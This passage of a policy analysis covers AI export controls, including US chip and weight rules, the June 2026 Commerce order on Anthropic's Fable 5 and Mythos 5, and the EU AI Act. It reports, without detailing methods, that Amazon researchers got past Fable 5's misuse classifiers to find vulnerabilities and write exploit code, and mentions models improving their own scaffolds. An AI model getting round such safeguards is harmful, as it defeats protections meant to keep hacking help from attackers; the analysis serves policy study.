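The final version, published in May 2022, also closed a loophole. Many hacking tools include encryption, which has its own entries and its own license exception. A seller could have escaped the limit on unauthorized use by adding encryption to a tool to move it into that category, so the department put the same limit into the encryption exception. According to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the rule had not changed as of August 2026, and it still cited the wrong paragraph for the limit on unauthorized use.

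### Effects on spyware sellers

There is limited evidence that these controls restrained spyware sellers. SIPRI concludes that export controls and sanctions "have yielded significant results" against the spread and misuse of spyware. But sanctions can directly cut off named companies or people, so this finding does not show how much the Wassenaar entries contributed.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The EU added intrusion software to its control list in 2015, but Hinck wrote that there were still reports of European companies selling surveillance toolkits to Middle Eastern dictators. SIPRI found that governments had made only limited use of the EU's 2021 end-use control. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) traced connections among 435 entities in the spyware market across 42 countries. The market therefore survived, but the count doesn't show how large it would have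 been without controls.

Enforcement is difficult because software crosses borders without passing a customs officer. SIPRI notes that licensing authorities need skills such as digital forensics, which they may not have. WorldECR (2025) reports that spyware running on cloud servers adds to the difficulty, and that some of it falls outside American controls if it is encrypted end to end. A seller can also operate from a country with weaker rules. Israel reduced its licensing requirements in 2016, months after trying to define intrusion software more rigorously.

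Britain and France have since begun the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. Supporters of its code of practice have committed to using export controls, but *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) finds that complexity and a lack of guidance limit what the controls can do. In November 2026 the United States joined Britain and France in backing voluntary guidelines for the industry. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that human rights groups consider the guidelines inadequate.

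### Writing a legal definition of a scaffold

The 2013 wording would be even broader if a legislature applied it to AI. Software that "operates" or "communicates with" a model includes every chat window. The narrower phrase "command and control" would not help much, because all scaffolds direct a model. The phrase worked better for hacking tools because it referred to intrusion software, which has far fewer uses than a general-purpose model.

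Bratus's objection to "standard execution path" suggests that a statute should also avoid defining a scaffold as software that enables a model to exceed its normal or intended abilities. A general-purpose model has no normal use against which a court could measure this, and a developer could describe the intended abilities so broadly that no scaffold would qualify. A definition based on observable features would be safer, because an inspector can establish whether a program calls a model repeatedly, gives it a command line or lets it act on outside systems without a person's approval.

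These features identify scaffolds but do not distinguish a hacking agent from a coding assistant. The American rule suggests making that distinction separately, by asking who will use the software and whether the owner of the target system has agreed. A company that rents out a hacking agent could ask for proof of the client's consent. It would also have to monitor how the customer used the agent, because a customer with permission to test one network could use it to attack another.

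Export law also has a rule for sellers who ship the parts of a system separately. The 2013 entry on internet surveillance covered only products that performed all of the listed functions. According to the 2015 proposal, American regulations also prohibited exporting equipment without a license if the exporter intended it to be combined with other equipment to make such a system. A similar rule for AI could cover someone who supplies a scaffold intending a customer to connect it to a particular model for an attack, without covering a programmer whose ordinary scaffold a stranger later misuses.

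A bigger gap is that American export controls generally do not apply to published software, and developers publish many scaffolds. Such an exemption protects researchers, but a seller could avoid the rule by giving the scaffold away and charging for support. Even a rule without the exemption would be hard to apply to a scaffold that a model has improved for itself, as the models in the Self-Harness experiment did. There may be no seller to check the customer, and the person running the model may not know what the new scaffold can do.

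## United States export controls on chips, model weights and remote computing

Chips are easier to regulate than software because they are physical objects, only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and engineers can measure how fast they calculate. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls on chips to slow China's progress in AI. In January 2025 it wrote a rule for model weights, which it never enforced. In November 2026 it turned to the computing power that foreign data centers rent out.

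### Chips defined by their performance

The first controls came on October 7, 2022, and covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They applied to chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a link to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its link carries exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

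Nvidia slowed the A100's chip-to-chip link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the new version in China as the A800. It later did the same to its stronger H100 and called the result the H800. Large groups of these chips lost some speed in training, but each chip calculated as fast as the original.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test for link speed. A chip was now controlled if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density (its score divided by its area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop customers from buying many small chips and combining them into the equivalent of a banned one. A second tier of controls began at 2,400 for less dense chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below that threshold.

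| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Link speed (GB/s) | Covered by the 2022 numbers? | Covered by the 2023 numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 was poor for training but good for inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's. A threshold based on calculation speed had therefore let through a chip well suited to running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, but it relented that summer.

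In a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider licenses for China case by case if a chip scored below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, whose score is more than six times the H20's, qualifies. The rule also required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration had already attached similar conditions to some large deals in the Middle East.

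Even a precise number can be hard for a contract manufacturer to apply, because it may not know what a customer's chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with this through a presumption that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left manufacturers fewer ways to do so.

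### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the chip controls to the whole world. The rule largely exempted close allies and capped the total computing power that most other countries could import at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. It also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list.

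The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts that threshold at roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, so a developer could not avoid the control by stopping a training run just below the threshold and finishing it as a separate step. Computing used to run the finished model did not count.

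In line with export law's usual exemption for published software, the entry excluded weights that a developer had published, whatever their training compute. A company would have needed a license to send its weights to a single customer in India, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the entry largely symbolic because of its exemptions. That is a little harsh, because the most valuable weights belonged to companies that did not intend to publish them, and larger training runs would soon have crossed the threshold.

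The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. This was sensible, since requiring a license for a model protects nobody if rivals can download a better one. But the control would cover less each time someone published a stronger open-weight model. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), which also cites an AISI estimate that the leading ones trail the best closed models on hacking by only four to seven months. If the rule had survived, its scope would have depended on what Chinese developers released.

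Days before the AI Diffusion Rule's general compliance date of May 15, 2025, given in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months and caused confusion about which older controls still applied. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to confirm that companies headquartered in China still needed licenses for chips wherever the companies were located, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The formal rescission in November 2026 also removed 4E091, the control on model weights.

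### What is left to control after publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), an article by a former State Department lawyer, states in its summary that "once model weights are published, developers lose control." It adds that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The most obvious time to control model weights is before they are published, and a government could require a license to publish them. But American export law has little power over a company that publishes its weights from China, as Moonshot AI did with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, sees the resulting dispute as more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what it can do.

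Export controls may also apply to information that a model produces. An essay in Just Security from the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam works, argues that export law covers controlled technical information whether a person or an AI produced it. A missile guidance design is as dangerous in a chatbot's answer as in a leaked document. This reading would also cover the output of open-weight models, but a government could rarely find out what someone generated at home.

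Hardware is a better candidate for control. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, as Hedlin notes, but others need specialized equipment, and anyone who wants to serve a large model to many customers or run thousands of agents needs a data center, even if the weights are public.

### Whether weights are speech

Requiring a license to publish weights would also face a First Amendment obstacle in the United States, because courts are especially skeptical of laws that require permission before speaking. The same question arose in the 1990s in disputes over encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

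Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code because people read source code, while weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In February 2026, a court gave this view some support when it upheld the dismissal of a challenge to New Jersey's law on 3D-printed gun files.

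Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for much stronger protection. He says that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including an AI, and that a developer's choices of training data, alignment goals and guardrails are editorial decisions like a publisher's. His argument is strongest against a law that dictates what a model may output. It is less clear that a right to read a model's answers includes a right to a copy of its weights, although a ban on sharing any capable model would also restrict access to many of those answers.

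Since nobody knows how the courts will decide, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system from the start. The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if it wanted to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof there.

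Those protections would be a large change for export control, where the 2018 statute exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review. They would also put time pressure on evaluators. A film board can watch a film in two hours, but evaluators may need weeks to learn what a model can do with good tools and a large token budget. If they approve a model too soon, they cannot withdraw the copies already released.

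### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent them in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that firms such as Megaspeed International built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

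This gap came from the bureau's own guidance. In 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). No item crosses a border when someone logs in to a remote computer, so there was no export to license.

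The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, mostly leaves that interpretation in place and regulates the chips in the data center instead. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This applies wherever the data center is located. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

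Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is the same score the bureau uses for single chips, and about 760 H200s together reach the threshold. The threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

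The rule also applies after the sale. If a data center bought its chips to serve Brazilian banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, that change needs a license, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original purchase. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers. Data centers that already served such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face possible restrictions on future exports.

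Chip exporters and data centers must therefore investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. That can be difficult when the renter is a new company in Singapore with investors elsewhere. The bureau covers some of this risk by separately requiring a license for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who owns the customer. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this license requirement if they file monthly reports.

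Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, are exempt from the remote computing control because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is understandable but awkward to enforce, because large Chinese internet companies develop both recommender systems and language models, and the same chips can run either. A data center operator that relies on the exemption would need to know what its customer is running and notice if that changes.

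### Early criticism

Much of the early comment concerned who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and inferred that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. If he is right, the agency that must now grant the licenses and investigate violations did not want that responsibility. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the administration issued the rule without first asking for comments. The rule is already in force, and the public has 60 days to respond.

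Morrison Foerster's lawyers call the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote access arrangements "significant but contestable". That status matters to companies that relied on the old advice. The lawyers also expect disputes over the threshold and over how to add up capacity across sites, and they suggest that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

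That advice points to a weakness in the threshold. If a customer rents 400 H200s from each of three unlinked data centers, each center may stay within 12 million TPP even though the customer's total exceeds it. Splitting a training run this way would be slow and difficult, but inference is easy to split because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate.

### From the chip toward its use

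The three attempts failed or fell short for different reasons. The chip controls relied on performance thresholds, which Nvidia could design around. Model weights were even harder to control because anyone can copy them and the rule did not cover published weights. The thresholds did cover the chips in Malaysia, and those chips stayed where the exporter had said they would. But chips are valuable for their calculations, which a customer can receive anywhere, and a more exact definition of the chip would not have prevented that.

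Even so, the government still regulates chips as objects. It lists them by performance, and it added five countries to the places where that list matters. In November it added a condition about who benefits from a chip after delivery, which is closer to a rule on users than a rule on uses. A Chinese hospital group would need a license to rent 1,000 H200s to search for new drugs, while an American company renting the same chips to build hacking agents would not need one under this control. Only the exemption for recommender systems depends on the purpose of the computing.

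The rule also covers inference. The bureau's explanation refers to "training or running" advanced models, although its summary stresses training, and the threshold counts chips regardless of their task. The limit is strict for training. Twelve million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at 40% of peak speed, as is typical in training, chips at the threshold would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 FLOP in the abandoned entry for model weights.

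The same limit allows a large amount of inference. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Chips just under the limit, running at 10% of peak speed, would process about 375,000 tokens per second. That would be enough for more than 600 hacking attempts a day at 50 million tokens each, the largest budget in AISI's short exercises. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be too high by a factor of several hundred before the rule interfered with a single attack. The control can limit how many customers a Chinese company serves or how many agents it runs at once, but not what one person can do with one model.

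TPP also measures speed rather than total computing, so a customer can stay just below the limit indefinitely and accumulate as much computing as it has time for. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, counts tonnes per year. Customers can also do more within a fixed limit each year as software improves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that developers now gain much of their performance from better algorithms, model designs and inference methods. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, concludes that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. They may still delay rivals, and it is probably fairest to judge the new rule by whether it does so.

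The rule is less clear about customers who rent a model instead of a chip. A Chinese company that buys billions of tokens from a model in a foreign data center is using that center's chips, and the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, so on a broad reading a large enough subscription might need a license. Subscriptions below 12 million TPP would not need one, however capable the model. The rule also appears not to cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. The government had already tried to restrict access to particular models in June 2026, with an order to Anthropic that started a dispute over whether such access is an export.

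## The June 2026 export order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, five months before its rule on rented chips, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether using a model on someone else's servers counts as an export.

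### One model, two products

Anthropic released both products on June 9. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as "two configurations of a new large language model" with the same weights. They have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program for organizations that defend critical software and infrastructure.

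Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI models that check conversations for signs of misuse. When they flag a request, such as one about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. But on hacking tests, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher at writing exploits. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so the safeguards account for that difference.

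Even the product names did not refer to fixed configurations. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards. Its launch post called this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

### Eighteen days

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter required a license to send the models abroad, transfer them between or within foreign countries, or release them to foreign persons in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

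According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the license requirement for certain users of Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the exempt users included more than 100 American companies, government agencies and other institutions. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

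Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, became available again before Fable 5, which stayed under the original order. That sequence makes sense if the department was judging the customers rather than the safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter, he cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

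| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same as Mythos 5 | Same as Fable 5 |
| Hacking safeguards | In place | Lifted |
| Users on June 9 | General public | Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12 letter | License for any foreign person | License for any foreign person |
| June 26 letter | No change | No license for listed institutions |
| June 30 letter | No license | No license |

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

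In his letter, Lutnick attributed the order to officials' fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Their concern followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

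David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, that Anthropic refused, and that officials turned to export controls as a last resort. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

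Semafor reported that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China. They apparently meant a South Korean telecommunications company.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, which supports the government's case. Anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had also disclosed at launch that AISI, in brief testing, made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. If the government waited until someone completed such a jailbreak, it might act too late.

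Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so it argued that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially stop new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out the process.

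More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

On June 30, Anthropic published more evidence, reporting that three less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Its June 12 statement had not mentioned exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

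Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic's evidence concerned what the Amazon researchers had obtained, while the government worried about what someone else might obtain with the same technique. More attempts or a larger token budget might have produced something worse. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos 5, which is relevant but does not rule out a worse result from further use.

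They also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to fix the problem. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability.

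Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

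### The legal tools

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a license for certain exports. The bureau does not have to publish a draft and invite comments first, as it normally would for a new rule. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review license applications.

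Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach "military-intelligence" uses or users in particular countries, including China and Russia. This end-use control would most naturally support an order about those countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, including a hospital in Denmark. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

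The other ground is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. This power fits a worldwide order better because it applies to a technology rather than a particular customer. But the same section requires an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying such technologies, and the four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed it.

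The order also relied on the deemed export rule. If a company in Boston shows controlled technical plans to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India even though nothing has left Massachusetts. The company needs a license if it would need one to send the plans to India. The rule covers the release of "technology" or source code to anyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident. The government could therefore claim that the order covered foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff.

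### Whether access is an export

All of this depends on whether Anthropic exports something when a foreign user gets an answer to a question. Rozenshtein considers three possible exports: the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to describe as technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that it might lock out some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards.

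Users do receive the models' answers, and on Rozenshtein's reading, some of those answers might count as technology under the regulations, which define the term to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Those items could include some hacking tools. But the letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop or use.

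The government would have the most trouble with access. The Bureau of Industry and Security had addressed cloud services in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarizes:

- In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad.
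- In 2011 it advised that the company does not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see a customer's controlled data.
- In 2014 it advised that letting customers use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

The 2014 opinion comes closest to Anthropic's situation. Latham & Watkins cautions that all three opinions depend on their specific facts and were not meant to cover every kind of cloud service.

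Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on the bureau's 2016 rule that a release must reveal the controlled technology, so potential access is not enough. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. The essay concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

Commerce could reply that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Some of the original model's ability then moves abroad without its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. This is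 a good answer for foreign users in the United States but a weaker one for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

Mayer Brown's lawyers also noted that if the department was treating the model itself as the controlled item, rather than its weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996 and was not about AI.

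The government could not easily have used other legal powers instead. The control list entry for model weights, 4E091, did not cover access to models, and the government was not enforcing it. The Treasury Department has used its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind those powers bars controls on "informational materials", and a court might well decide that a chatbot's answers qualify.

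### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security require licenses when foreign persons use controlled items over the internet. The bureau could do so if the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

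Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that the bureau lacked this power. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, had said that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote access to advanced chips. His statement counts against the department's position but does not settle the question, since Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about an existing one.

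The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where an earlier House version had also made no progress. Congress Docket's June 2026 tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, shows no action after January 13. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The department's November 2026 rule reduced the pressure to act by licensing the chips in foreign data centers instead.

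Even if the bill passed, it would not automatically cover a hosted model. The bureau would still have to decide which items to control. The Senate's text also refers to people who use controlled items to train dangerous models, which is different from asking a finished model for help with hacking.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on June 23. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the export control statute. The company also raised the argument about informational materials.

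Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never ruled on the order.

The uncertainty benefits the government because a company that receives a similar letter must either withdraw a product at once or risk criminal penalties to test a legal theory. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order.

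### What a narrower order could have named

The order covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although the reported bypass concerned only Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had already lifted the hacking safeguards for Mythos 5's users, so they had none to bypass. The order also covered every use of Fable 5, including the vast majority of sessions, in which the classifiers never intervened. Yet it did not cover Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later said could reproduce the behavior in Amazon's report.

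Anthropic fixed the problem by changing the configuration and reported no change to the weights. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. An order aimed at the configuration could have required a license for Fable 5 only until CAISI confirmed that new safeguards blocked the technique.

Commerce could also have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running on the condition that Anthropic send a wider range of software requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with most biology and chemistry requests. Programmers would have lost a better model for a while, but people who used Fable 5 to translate documents or analyze accounts would have kept it. Anthropic also would not have needed to know anyone's nationality. An order like this would have to specify what the safeguards must achieve, because developers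 update classifiers often and a rule about one version of a classifier would soon be out of date.

The concern about China called for a rule on who could receive Mythos 5. Anthropic knew who its partners were, so the department could have named the partner it was worried about. Fable 5 had far too many users to name, but an order limited to the countries covered by section 744.22 would have matched the military reason in the letter. Latham & Watkins suggests that cloud companies screen users by location and internet address. A capable intelligence service could disguise both, so screening would have been a partial barrier at best.

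Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested a published control that would apply to any model meeting the same technical criteria. The bureau could have put it in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. It would apply equally to all developers, and they would know in advance what to avoid. It would also have to specify the tools and token budget for the tests. If Anthropic's results are right, a threshold low enough to catch what Amazon found would have covered many models already on the market.

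An order could instead depend on how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

1. How much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do.
2. How many kinds of attack it works for.
3. How little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
4. How easily other people can find the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. But the scale does not yet include a threshold for withdrawing a product, and the companies writing it have an interest in setting that threshold high. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that this kind of oversight makes AI companies gatekeepers even though their commercial incentives may not match the public interest.

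The best argument for the broad order is that it could be issued quickly. Officials who do not yet know what else a bypass makes possible may reasonably stop everything first and make exceptions later, and a hosted model can be switched back on. That would justify an order lasting a few days while evaluators test the safeguards, but Lutnick's letter had no end date and stayed in force until he chose to replace it.

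## The EU AI Act's separate duties for models and systems

The American order on Fable 5 applied to a model, its safeguards and almost all of its users. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in July 2026, has separate rules for models and systems. Providers of general-purpose models have duties that depend on the model's abilities, estimated mainly from training compute. Duties for systems depend on the system's intended purpose. A scaffold is part of the system and uses no training compute, so adding one can make a model far more capable without changing the model's legal category.

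### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Nobody could list all those tasks, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two indicators: the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some models meet both conditions but are not general-purpose, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

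The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It doesn't matter where the provider is based or whether it charges for the model. If a developer uploads a model's weights to a public website, the developer rather than the website is the provider. A developer can also count as placing a model on the market without releasing it, if its internal use of the model is essential to something it offers customers or affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that doesn't release its best model might therefore have duties if its public products depend on that model.

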